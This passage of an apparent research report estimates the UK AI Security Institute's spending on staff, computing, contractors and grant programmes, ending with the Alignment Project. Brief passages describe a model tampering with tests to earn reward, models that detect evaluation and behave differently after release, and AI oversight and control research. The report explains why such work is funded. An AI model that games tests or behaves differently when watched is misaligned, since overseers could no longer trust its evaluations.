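Parliamentary questions may work better. In January 2026 a question to DSIT asked for a breakdown of one line in the 2024–25 accounts, "Deliver an ambitious industrial strategy". A week later the minister Ian Murray listed its parts to the nearest thousand pounds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). They included £42.4 million for the Office for Life Sciences, which, like AISI, is a unit inside government. DSIT's payment lists put the two units under separate headings, so the department should be able to produce AISI's actual spending just as easily. That figure would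 replace the estimates below.

### Staff

AISI has published its number of technical staff more often than its total workforce. The earliest figure is 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce, from a written parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament. The government used the Taskforce name only from September to early November 2023.

| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 14 researchers |
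| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |
| March 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |

Growth was fast even before AISI launched: the Taskforce tripled the capacity of its technical research team between its two progress reports of 2023, according to the trade association techUK (2024). Later figures are harder to compare, since "technical staff" may include engineers who would not count as researchers. "More than 100" is also vague, and the number may have passed 100 well before March 2026. The AI Security Institute already used the phrase "100+ technical staff" on the web page for its Frontier AI Trends Report, which came out during 2025–26.

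These figures exclude the policy, operations and strategy teams, whose members AISI recruited from places including the prime minister's office, the national security community and start-ups. Some people who work at AISI may also not be on its payroll. In a paragraph about secondments in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), DSIT said it had brought in more than 100 outside experts since April 2024. A secondee usually keeps a job with another employer, which may continue to pay part of the salary.

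The payroll therefore has to be estimated, and the table below shows three estimates for 2025–26. The cost of each person includes the employer's pension contributions and taxes, so £160,000 corresponds to a salary of around £110,000. The staff numbers are averages for the year, and those for other staff are guesses.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 | 110 | 150 |
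| Cost of each | £130,000 | £160,000 | £190,000 |
| Other staff | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Cost of each | £80,000 | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| Payroll | £17.0m | £24.8m | £38.5m |
| Share of the £66m allocation | 26% | 38% | 58% |

The central version is the most plausible, but it could be far too high or too low. AISI's leaders include former team leads from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a few very highly paid hires would raise the average. But Hogarth said in 2023 that his team could not match what companies paid, and civil service pay limits tend to hold down everyone else's salaries. Even in the high version, more than £27 million would be left for other costs.

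The payroll was much smaller in 2024–25. If the number of technical staff rose steadily from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in March 2026, AISI had about 45 on average during that year. At the central costs, and with the same ratio of other staff to technical staff, the payroll would have been about £10 million, or a sixth of the allocation. AISI may have hired faster at first, but even with an average of 80 technical staff, the payroll would have been about £18 million, less than a third of the allocation.

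DSIT's total pay bill would not narrow these estimates much, because AISI's technical staff made up only a few per cent of the more than 3,000 people the core department employed in 2024–25.

### Computing

AISI buys computing time from commercial cloud providers, uses public supercomputers, and tests AI companies' models on the companies' own servers. Only the cloud time would normally be a cost to AISI, and it is also the hardest of the three to find figures for.

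The public supercomputers are the best documented. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, and DSIT has committed £1 billion to expanding the AI Research Resource, the network to which it belongs. AISI's priority access to these machines does not come out of its budget. As a rough guide to what the access might be worth, if AISI had constant use of 250 AI chips and a commercial provider charged £2 an hour for each, renting them would cost about £4.4 million a year. Four times as many chips would cost £17.5 million, more than a quarter of AISI's allocation.

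The AI Group's budget isn't a good substitute for AISI's, because it also paid for a supercomputer project. The group underspent on that project by £21.3 million in 2025–26, an amount equal to almost a third of AISI's allocation.

DSIT's payment lists give little information about AISI's spending on commercial cloud services. The department publishes monthly lists of its payments over £25,000, showing which team incurred each cost. The lists for May 2024 and March 2025 include no payments to a named cloud provider under AISI's heading, but this is weak evidence of low spending because DSIT withheld the names of several AISI suppliers in May 2024.

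Some of AISI's costs could also be recorded under central purchasing. In March 2025 DSIT spent about £372,000 on computer equipment through a corporate account for costs that it recharges to other teams. If AISI buys cloud computing through a department-wide contract, those payments could also appear under corporate services. On 31 March DSIT paid the energy department £9.3 million in rent, and the list does not show how much of this, if any, was for AISI's offices.

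The AI companies provide the third kind of computing. Closed models normally run on their developers' servers when AISI tests them, so the developer pays unless AISI does. Emran Mian, DSIT's top official, wrote in the 2025–26 accounts that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". He did not mention whether AISI pays.

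According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI found in one long test that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. Researchers have to repeat such tests many times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. To use invented numbers, if AISI made 50,000 attempts at long tasks in a year, and each used £20 of computing at the companies' normal prices, the total would be £1 million. This suggests that free access is worth much less than AISI's payroll unless the testing is on a far larger scale. The main benefit to AISI is probably seeing models before their release, which it could not buy at any normal price.

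### Bought services

DSIT's lists for May 2024 and March 2025 include 11 payments under AISI's heading, totalling £2.14 million. Both months fall in the 2024–25 financial year.

| Supplier | Month | Payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | March 2025 | 2 | £702,730 |
| Faculty | May 2024 | 1 | £374,223 |
| Pattern Labs | March 2025 | 1 | £260,100 |
| Trail of Bits | May 2024 | 1 | £79,609 |
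| Names withheld | May 2024 | 6 | £723,292 |
| Total | | 11 | £2,139,954 |

The four suppliers DSIT named are technology companies. Three have American addresses, and the fourth, Faculty, is a British AI company. Hogarth had named Trail of Bits as a partner in 2023 without giving the value of its agreement. The DSIT list for May 2024 gives a price for at least one piece of that work, though Trail of Bits may have received other payments.

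DSIT's descriptions are too general to show what AISI bought. DSIT recorded seven of the eight payments in May 2024 as research and development expenditure and the other as technical advice. It recorded all three payments in March 2025 as consultancy, though the work may not have changed much, since AISI was paying specialist security companies in both months. Only the two payments to Gray Swan have a label that hints at the subject, "Safety – Cyber". DSIT recorded none of the 11 payments as a grant.

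At the average rate of these two months, AISI would make about £12.8 million a year in large payments to suppliers, a fifth of its 2024–25 allocation. Two months is a very small sample, though, and neither may be typical. All three March payments were made on 30 or 31 March, just before the financial year ended, when government teams often settle bills. Quieter months could bring the yearly total well below £12.8 million, and a few large contracts could push it far above. The other ten monthly lists for 2024–25 would show the total for payments over £25,000.

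Anyone adding up AISI's payments would need to select them by AISI's heading, not by supplier or programme. Faculty, for example, also works for other parts of DSIT. In March 2025 it received five payments worth about £178,000 from teams dealing with online harms and government science, and none from AISI. Programme labels are even less reliable, because AISI shared them with DSIT's AI policy team. In May 2024 that team paid the Home Office £6.4 million for "project management costs" under a label that also appears beside one of AISI's payments. Counting by label would have made AISI's spending that month look more than six times as high as it was.

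DSIT also publishes the lists late. By 31 July 2026, they ran only to September 2025, leaving out the second half of the 2025–26 financial year. Payments made after AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 should appear in that department's lists instead.

### What the contracts are for

Contract notices describe the work better. The government publishes them on its procurement website, Find a Tender, and commercial services such as Stotles collect them for companies seeking public contracts.

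The largest contract described here is worth £5 million before VAT. According to the notice on Find a Tender, AISI wanted a supplier of research and evaluations to support decisions about AI security risks and ways to reduce them. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, which appears to describe the same contract, names the supplier as Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. The title refers to tests of how well a model can hack and how well it can act on its own. AISI also does this work itself, so the contract seems to add to its staff's capacity.

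A second notice on Find a Tender covers AISI's need for "tool-enabled bio evals", presumably tests of how much a model can help with biological tasks when it can use software tools, such as a search engine or a program for analysing DNA. A model can often do more with tools, so a test without them might understate the danger. The buyer is DSIT, and the notice's title is only a number, 235084, so searching the titles for AISI or biology would miss it.

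AISI also buys research that does not involve testing models. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists a £348,959 contract with RAND Europe for methods of identifying and monitoring the risks of using advanced AI in critical national infrastructure, the systems that supply essentials such as power and water. The results are meant to help government departments and regulators prepare.

Adding a contract's value to the monthly payments would count some money twice. The £5 million is the value of the whole contract, which AISI will pay in instalments as the supplier does the work, and each instalment above £25,000 should appear in a monthly list. If the work took two years, it would cost £2.5 million a year, or about a fifth of the estimated yearly spending on suppliers. AISI may also pay less than the full value if it needs less work than planned. Notices are therefore most useful for showing what AISI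 buys, and the payment lists for how much it spends.

### How much the estimates leave over

Together, the estimates for staff and suppliers cover only part of AISI's allocation in each of the two years.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | about £64.5m | £66m |
| Payroll (central estimate) | about £10m | about £25m |
| Large payments to suppliers | about £13m | about £13m |
| Everything else | about £41m | about £28m |

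The supplier figure for 2025–26 repeats the previous year's. AISI had more staff to manage contracts by then, so the true figure may well be higher.

"Everything else" includes commercial computing, grants, travel, offices, smaller bills from suppliers and any unspent money. Grants can account for only part of it, since AISI's grants total over £15 million across all years, according to its website. In 2025–26, computing and grants could plausibly account for most of the remaining £28 million, because large cloud experiments are expensive and AISI had more than 100 technical staff who might want to run them.

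The £41 million for 2024–25 is much harder to explain. Even if AISI had paid out more than £10 million in grants, it would have needed to spend about £30 million on computing and other costs, or more than £650,000 for each of its 45 technical staff, on average. AISI may have hired faster than the estimate assumes, or paid more to suppliers in the other ten months, which would explain part of the sum. But it probably also left a substantial part of its allocation unspent. Comparing philanthropic grants with the full £64.5 million would therefore overstate what the government spent that year, perhaps by tens of millions of pounds.

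## Award records: Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

The UK government announced £13.5 million for AISI's first two grant programmes, but published awards account for at most £4 million of it, which went to 20 British-led projects under the Systemic AI Safety Grants. A larger second phase of those grants does not seem to have opened, and AISI does not appear to have named any winners of its next programme, the Challenge Fund.

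### The systemic grants

Systemic AI safety means protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and power grids. Most of AISI's work concerns the models themselves. Both approaches can address the same threat. A developer could stop its model from producing fake images, while a systemic project might look for ways to stop social media platforms from spreading them. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* draws the same distinction for cyber attacks. AISI's testers measure how much a model helps an attacker, and systemic researchers look for weak points in the infrastructure under attack.

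Michelle Donelan announced the programme at the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. It was worth "up to £8.5 million", according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. AISI expected to make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite "more substantial proposals", according to the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024).

When applications opened on 15 October, the government valued Phase 1 at £4 million. The other £4.5 million was to follow as later phases opened, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Each grant could be worth up to £200,000 and last 12 months, so Phase 1 could cost at most £4 million if AISI kept to 20 awards.

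### How the money reached the researchers

AISI chose the winners, but UKRI ran the competition and paid out the money through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which mainly funds businesses. In May the government had also named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a partner. The institute was no longer listed as a partner in October, and it later won one of the grants.

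Applicants had six weeks, until 26 November 2024, to send a proposal with a rough budget. Outside reviewers then drew up a shortlist. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random, according to its applicant FAQ, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*. Shortlisted teams had until 9 January 2025 to supply a detailed budget. An expert panel assessed their proposals, and AISI made the final selection.

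UKRI paid each grant to the British organisation leading the project. Universities, companies, charities and public bodies could all apply. Researchers abroad could join only as partners of the lead organisation, which could share up to 30 per cent of the grant with them (£60,000 of a £200,000 award).

UKRI pays the recipients, so DSIT's payment lists should show at most a transfer to UKRI. A search of those lists for AISI's grants to Oxford or Edinburgh would probably find nothing. This may be one reason none of the AISI payments DSIT listed for March 2025 was a grant. UKRI normally publishes the value of its awards in an online database, Gateway to Research, so the exact sums may be there.

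AISI planned to start the grants on 5 February 2025, according to its *Systemic Safety Grants*, but it did not announce the winners until 3 April. If the projects started on time, about 15 per cent of the work fell in 2024–25, but if they started in April, all of the money belongs to 2025–26.

### The 20 winners

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications for Systemic AI Safety Grants and funded 20, fewer than one in 15, according to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. More than 150 reviewers had shortlisted 82. The £4.5 million kept back for later phases would have covered at least 22 of the 62 shortlisted projects that were rejected, at the maximum grant of £200,000 each.

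A university is the first-named organisation in 17 of the 20 projects, with three for Oxford and two each for Edinburgh and King's College London. The first-named organisations in the other three projects are the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive (the workplace safety regulator) and Newton's Tree, a healthcare AI company. Only two projects list a foreign organisation: one has partners in Canada and the other in Australia. Under the 30 per cent limit, at most £120,000 of the programme's money could have gone abroad.

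One of the Oxford projects, led by Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi, concerns AI agents that control a computer's operating system, opening files and running programs as a person would. Such an agent could delete or leak its user's files by mistake or by following a malicious instruction. The project's title refers to ways of evaluating and certifying these agents. At the Turing Institute, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell won a grant to study AI-generated disinformation during security incidents, when fake content could help turn public anger into disorder.

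Each of these two grants is worth up to £200,000. AISI announced only that ceiling for these and the other 18 projects, and the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* gives the same figure. Applicants usually ask for close to the maximum, so the 20 awards together probably cost between £3 million and £4 million.

Philanthropic funders would not count every project as AI safety work. They would probably count the Oxford study of agents, but an Edinburgh project on AI guidance for investment strategies and a Coventry study of artificial training data for self-driving cars are further from the catastrophic risks that worry the main AI safety donors. None of the 20 grants went to a specialist AI safety organisation of the kind those donors often support, partly because AISI wanted to fund groups of which it had "little awareness". Counting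 the full £4 million as AI safety funding therefore uses a broader definition than most donors apply to their own grants.

### The second phase

Phase 2, a £4.5 million competition, most likely never opened. AISI told applicants that Phase 1 would succeed if it identified "promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2". The 12-month Phase 1 projects should have finished by spring 2026, a natural time to open the next round. AISI's list of its own posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes the Phase 1 call and winners but no call for Phase 2. The list is incomplete, so a call could be missing, but AISI would have needed to publicise a competition of that size to attract applicants.

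Seven weeks before AISI named the Phase 1 winners, Kyle renamed the institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. Several winning projects fit that remit poorly, including one on the privacy problems of smart glasses and other wearable devices and another on AI in the workplace.

The money for Phase 2 may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which AISI opened 19 days after changing its name. The fund was worth £5 million, slightly more than the £4.5 million left over. But the government called it "fresh funding" and did not mention the systemic grants at the launch. If the £4.5 million was moved, adding the two announcements together counts it twice, and the government promised only about £9 million in total.

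### The Challenge Fund

The government launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for four areas of research, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*:

- **Safeguards** are the protections that stop people from misusing a model, for example to plan an attack.
- **Control** covers ways for people to monitor an AI system and intervene, even when it is acting on its own.
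- **Alignment** means making AI systems pursue what people intend them to.
- **Societal resilience** is the ability of finance, healthcare and energy systems to cope when AI fails or someone misuses it. This area overlaps with the systemic grants.

Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply to the Challenge Fund, and they didn't need a British partner. Businesses could not apply, although they had been eligible for the systemic grants. Challenge Fund grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so £5 million would pay for 25 to 100 projects.

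AISI ran this competition itself, in two rounds described on its grants page. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and AISI took up to 12 weeks to decide whom to invite to the next round. Those invited worked with an AISI staff member on a full application, usually for four to six weeks, then waited up to 12 more weeks for a decision. Projects were to start within four weeks of signing a grant agreement. The government had promised in its press release to announce the winners within 12 weeks, which would have required AISI to work much faster than these maximum times.

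If a Canadian university applied on the last day, 1 August 2025, and every step took as long as AISI allowed, its project would begin about 34 weeks later, at the end of March 2026. It would begin later if the agreement took time to sign. This timetable fits the start date of 1 April 2026 listed on Contracts Finder (2025), the government website where AISI advertised the fund.

AISI normally pays at the end of a project, once it has approved a final report, though it may agree to pay in instalments at set milestones. Until it pays, the university has to cover the researchers' salaries, which is much easier for a large university than for a small non-profit with few reserves. If the Canadian project lasted a year, AISI would not pay the university until 2027–28, three financial years after ministers announced the money. The government's accounts may record the cost earlier, as the researchers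 do the work.

In mid-2025 the AI Security Institute published guidance on eligible costs because budgeting had been "a common source of confusion" for applicants. It also revised its list of priority research topics and held a second webinar. On 3 July it advertised the fund again on Contracts Finder (2025), with the same closing date and range of grants. The two notices describe one fund, so their values should not be added together.

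### Did anyone receive a Challenge Fund grant?

No list of Challenge Fund winners seems to exist. In its posts up to late October 2026, AISI announced the systemic awards and the Alignment Project, a larger fund it runs with other funders, but no Challenge Fund awards. Neither Contracts Finder notice names a recipient. Both carry the website's standard wording for a closed opportunity, which applies whether the department is still considering applicants or has found no suitable ones. The number of awards, their recipients and their total value are therefore unknown.

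AISI may have made the grants without announcing them, which would not be surprising if it approved applications one at a time instead of choosing a single group of winners. It may also have steered some applicants, especially those working on alignment, towards the Alignment Project, where grants could be five times as large. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, an AISI document, addresses whether unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants could reuse their applications there, so AISI evidently expected some people to apply to both.

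The government's payment lists could settle the question. AISI pays Challenge Fund recipients itself, and departments must list payments above £25,000. Even the smallest grant is twice that, so each one should appear unless AISI splits it into small instalments. But the lists DSIT had published by the end of July 2026 stop too early to include most of the projects AISI might have funded.

| Programme | Announced | Opened to applicants | Awards published | Value of published awards |
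|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic grants, Phase 1 | £4m | £4m | 20 | Up to £4m |
| Systemic grants, later phases | £4.5m | None found | None | – |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | £5m | None found | Unknown |
| Total | £13.5m | £9m | 20 | Up to £4m |

The published awards come to at most 30 per cent of the money announced. If AISI has also committed the whole Challenge Fund, the share committed would be two-thirds.

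### Smaller and newer schemes

In November 2024 AISI offered a bounty for tests of how well AI models can act on their own. It also wanted to buy or license agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and helps it recover from errors. AISI said people whose proposals passed the first round would receive £2,000 for computing. A successful test would typically earn £3,000 to £15,000, at a rate of £100 to £200 per hour of work. AISI extended the deadline by two weeks because more people were interested than it had expected.

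AISI advertised the bounty publicly, but it was buying tests for its own use, so the payments belong with contracts rather than grants. They were also small. Even 50 successful tests at £15,000 each would have cost £750,000, less than a fifth of Phase 1 of the systemic grants.

AISI also funded Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to interview AI researchers in 2024 about how far AI might automate their work. Epoch AI asked them how to test for the abilities AI would need to do this, which is directly relevant to AISI's evaluations. The project therefore looks more like commissioned research than a grant, though AISI's summary does not give the terms or price.

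AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project* that in 2026 it was unlikely to run another programme like that one but expected to run "further academic grant programs". None had appeared in its list of posts by late October. That month, the government announced £120 million for AISI, some of which could go to grants because research is one of the money's purposes. The same package includes the National Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund and a £15 million AI challenge prize. Neither is a continuation of AISI's Challenge Fund, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* lists both separately from AISI's money.

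## Award records: the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is AISI's largest grant programme, and companies, donors and other governments help fund it. By August 2026 it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects. AISI does not appear to have published its own contribution, which was probably between £5 million and £12 million. If so, most of the money came from others.

### What the fund offers

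Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, since both earn the reward. People can catch the cheating by reading the code, but that gets harder as AI systems do longer and more difficult work on their own. On the Alignment Project's website, the UK AI Security Institute described today's methods of training and controlling AI as "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow".

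AISI asked for research on how to stop an AI system from doing harm even when it tries to, and on how to build systems that would not try. It wanted ideas from fields such as economics, cognitive science and cryptography. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI's researchers wrote that they deliberately chose areas they thought the AI safety community "currently underrates".

Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get computing time, for which Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. The AI Security Institute gives each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who helps improve the proposal and usually holds monthly calls with the team once the project starts.

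Companies can also apply, but they may receive venture capital instead of a grant. This money should not count as a grant, because the investor takes a share of the company and hopes to sell it later at a profit.

The Alignment Project pays recipients monthly in arrears, provided they report on their progress. This is easier for small organisations than waiting until the end of a project, when the Challenge Fund normally pays.

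### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund started on 30 July 2025 with "over £15 million", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. On 20 February 2026, ministers raised the total to over £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), almost half of the £12 million increase. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not give the amounts from Microsoft and the other new backers.

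| Kind of backer | Names | Sums published |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | – | None found |
| Other UK public bodies | UKRI, ARIA | None found |
| Foreign governments | Canada, Australia | Canada: C$1m (just over £0.5m) |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS | OpenAI: £5.6m; AWS: up to £5m in credits |
| Philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None found |
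| Investment firms | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None found |

The published cash contributions come to about £6.1 million, less than a quarter of the total. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported the Canadian sum and put the whole fund at C$29 million at the time, or about £16 million.

The Alignment Project has fewer separate contributions than named backers. Canada's AI safety institute and the research charity CIFAR are both listed as official backers, but the institute's money goes through CIFAR. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and may not have added money of its own. Anthropic's contribution may be in kind, since Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that AWS and Anthropic would supply computing resources.

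The backers also do not seem to pay everything into one account. Canada's money went to four Canadian projects, which receive up to C$165,000 (about £90,000) a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute whose researchers lead two of the four, named a CIFAR programme as the source of the funding. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced a grant from DSIT itself. AISI runs the selection, but different backers can pay for different winners, so the Alignment Project is closer to a shared competition than to a common fund.

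### AISI's own share

If all of the new money in February 2026 came from the other backers, AISI contributed at most about £14.5 million, which is the £15 million at launch minus Canada's share. That maximum falls to £9.5 million if the £15 million included the AWS credits. The credits may well have been additional, because AISI's guidance for applicants describes the £15 million as funds "available for distribution" and mentions a "substantial compute budget" separately.

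UKRI, ARIA, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, all backers at launch, also contributed. The table below assumes that each gave about as much as Canada.

| | AWS credits on top of the £15m | AWS credits within the £15m |
|---|---|---|
| Total at launch | £15m | £15m |
| AWS credits | – | –£5m |
| Canada | –£0.5m | –£0.5m |
| Six other backers at £0.5m each | –£3m | –£3m |
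| Left for AISI | £11.5m | £6.5m |

The £0.5 million is a guess. Schmidt Sciences or ARIA could easily have given more, which would lower AISI's share, so £5 million is a sensible lower end for the range. AISI's share would be higher if a backer provided only advice or a small amount of credit.

AISI's website lists over £15 million for grants. Subtracting up to £4 million for the systemic grants and £5 million for the Challenge Fund leaves about £6 million for the Alignment Project. This is weak evidence, since the £15 million may be the Alignment Project's total at launch, including other backers' money.

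The grant to the ELLIS Institute shows that DSIT paid out some cash. It supports five full-time researchers for two years, who would cost £500,000 to £800,000 in total at £50,000 to £80,000 each per year. Some of this may not be British taxpayers' money, because another backer could have passed its contribution through the department.

AISI seems to have planned to spend its share quickly. It recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the fund as a whole. The original timetable called for decisions by 19 November 2025, with projects starting about two weeks after an agreement was signed. A four-month project could then have finished around the end of the financial year in March 2026. But AISI announced the winners three months late, and the ELLIS Institute's grant runs for two years. AISI will therefore spend much of its money in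 2026–27 and 2027–28.

### The first 60 projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 of them (59%), in eight countries. About one application in 13 succeeded, a slightly higher rate than for the systemic grants.

If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000. The average in cash would be about £370,000 if the total includes £5 million in AWS credits. Four Canadian projects sharing C$1 million would receive about £140,000 each, less than a third of the £450,000 average.

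AISI highlighted three projects in its announcement to show the range of the research. It did not give the grant amounts, so each could be between £50,000 and £1 million, or more if the backers made an exception.

In one computer science project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker with goals of its own might have a reason to deceive. The system also tracks where information from the web came from and how far to trust it.

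Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead an economics project that applies mechanism design to the rules surrounding AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that people who follow their own interests still produce a good result. Auction rules, for example, affect whether bidders reveal what they would pay. Bergemann, Morris and their team are also studying memory, because developers can control an AI system's memory in a way that employers cannot control a worker's. A system that forgets each conversation, for instance, would be less able to carry out a plan across many of them.

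Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the training process. Developers train a model with an optimiser, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many different sets of numbers can give equally good results in training but make the model behave differently afterwards, and it is hard to predict which set the optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop Energy Conserving Descent, a method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The team will test it on a larger scale and try to use it to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

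Researchers on the ELLIS Institute's project are studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that recognizes a test may behave well during it and differently after release, which would make AISI's evaluations misleading. At Stanford, Benjamin Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

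### Available or awarded

In February 2026 the UK government wrote that some £27 million "will now be made available" through the fund and promised a second round, but it left unclear whether the first 60 projects would receive all of that money. By August the AI Security Institute wrote on the project's website that over £27 million "were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round.

The August wording is probably right. OpenAI said in February that its contribution would let the fund support more vetted projects "in the current round", so at least that part of the new money was not for later. The backers could also have added a few projects from the shortlist after February, which would explain why 60 became "over 60". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less exact in written answers to Parliament. In December 2025 he described a consortium distributing "up to £15m", and in March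 2026 "up to £27m", although the government's announcements had put both totals at "over" those amounts.

The £27 million is therefore the best figure for what the backers committed in the first round, including any in-kind support. It overstates what they had paid out by the end of 2026, because projects can last two years.

### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the winners in February, it said that applications for the next round would open "this summer". A few weeks later, its *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected reopening date. By August, AISI was describing a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

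AISI gave no reason on the project's website. Lack of money is one likely explanation. If the first round used the whole £27 million, a second round would have needed new contributions from AISI or its partners. The Treasury did not announce AISI's extra £120 million until October.

Staff losses may have mattered as much. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave for family reasons and start a non-profit for alignment research, while continuing to advise AISI. Other researchers from AISI's alignment team helped found a non-profit called Resolution, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, and this may be the one Irving meant. The fund depends heavily on such people. In the first round, research sponsors had to help 101 shortlisted teams within about four weeks and then supervise 60 projects, so running another round while those projects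 were under way would have been difficult even with a full team.

The government's decision to move AISI to the Cabinet Office in July probably also made it harder to open the round, since the fund used DSIT's system for grant applications. But AISI had expected to open it that summer, so it may have dropped the plan before the move.

### The case for pooling money

Sharing a competition saves work. AISI's reviewers had to read the 800 applications only once, and the £12 million that arrived later could go to proposals they had already assessed. A donor acting alone would have needed its own call, reviewers and contracts. Applicants also benefit because they can reach more than a dozen backers with one form.

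Each backer can also do something the others cannot easily do. British subsidy rules may exclude an enterprise that has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years, but a private investor can still invest in it. AWS can supply computing that a donor would have to buy. Canada can support Canadian researchers without building a programme as large as Britain's.

The fund was large for its field when it started. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, estimated that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, compared with about $20 million for the new fund. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. The comparison somewhat overstates the Alignment Project's relative size, because it covers one year of Open Philanthropy's grants, while the Alignment Project's projects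 can last two years. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, at £59 million, was much bigger than the Alignment Project. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questioned whether spending on safety could keep up with the industry's growth even with the new backers.

Irving made a broader argument for funding researchers outside the AI companies. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies, which have the best models and the most computing. He now calls that "a bad take". He thinks company safety teams tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers may find the ones that work. OpenAI made a similar point about its own contribution, adding that outside research would be especially valuable if today's main methods stop working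 as models improve.

Pooling makes the spending harder to count. A hypothetical £1 million from Schmidt Sciences would be part of the Alignment Project's £27 million and could also appear in Schmidt Sciences' own list of grants, in which case adding the two totals would count it twice. It is safer to count each contribution once, under whoever supplied it. AISI's share would then count as AISI spending, the money from UKRI and ARIA as other public spending, and the rest as foreign, company or philanthropic money.

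### Companies paying for research on their own products

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million. If the total includes the AWS credits, OpenAI and Amazon together supplied almost two-fifths, before counting anything from Microsoft or Anthropic. All four companies sell AI models or the computing that runs them. Their customers and regulators would care about research showing that the models cannot be trusted, so the companies have a reason to prefer some findings to others.

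AISI has rules that limit a backer's influence. It considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. The research sponsors, who get to know the applicants, do not sit on the panel that assesses full proposals, and a separate board makes the funding decisions. OpenAI said its money would not "influence the existing process". Reviewers had already assessed the proposals when OpenAI announced its contribution, which supports this claim.

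The timing argument does not apply to Anthropic and AWS, which joined at launch. AISI's guidance also allows unnamed "certain funders" to add their own scores to applications. Under the same guidance, any restrictions on publishing results are decided case by case, depending on the funder. A company could use either provision to avoid awkward research. AISI could remove most of the doubt by publishing which funder paid for each project and whether that funder had scored it.

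Two members of the advisory board, which guides the fund's research focus, also have potential conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. AISI did not explain in its announcement how it had handled either case. Both were well qualified to advise, and a fund that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of the leading experts in a small field.

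Similar ties exist elsewhere in AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes SaferAI, which rates companies on how they manage risk. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Anthropic has consistently come first in SaferAI's ratings. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, so the tie does not prove bias.

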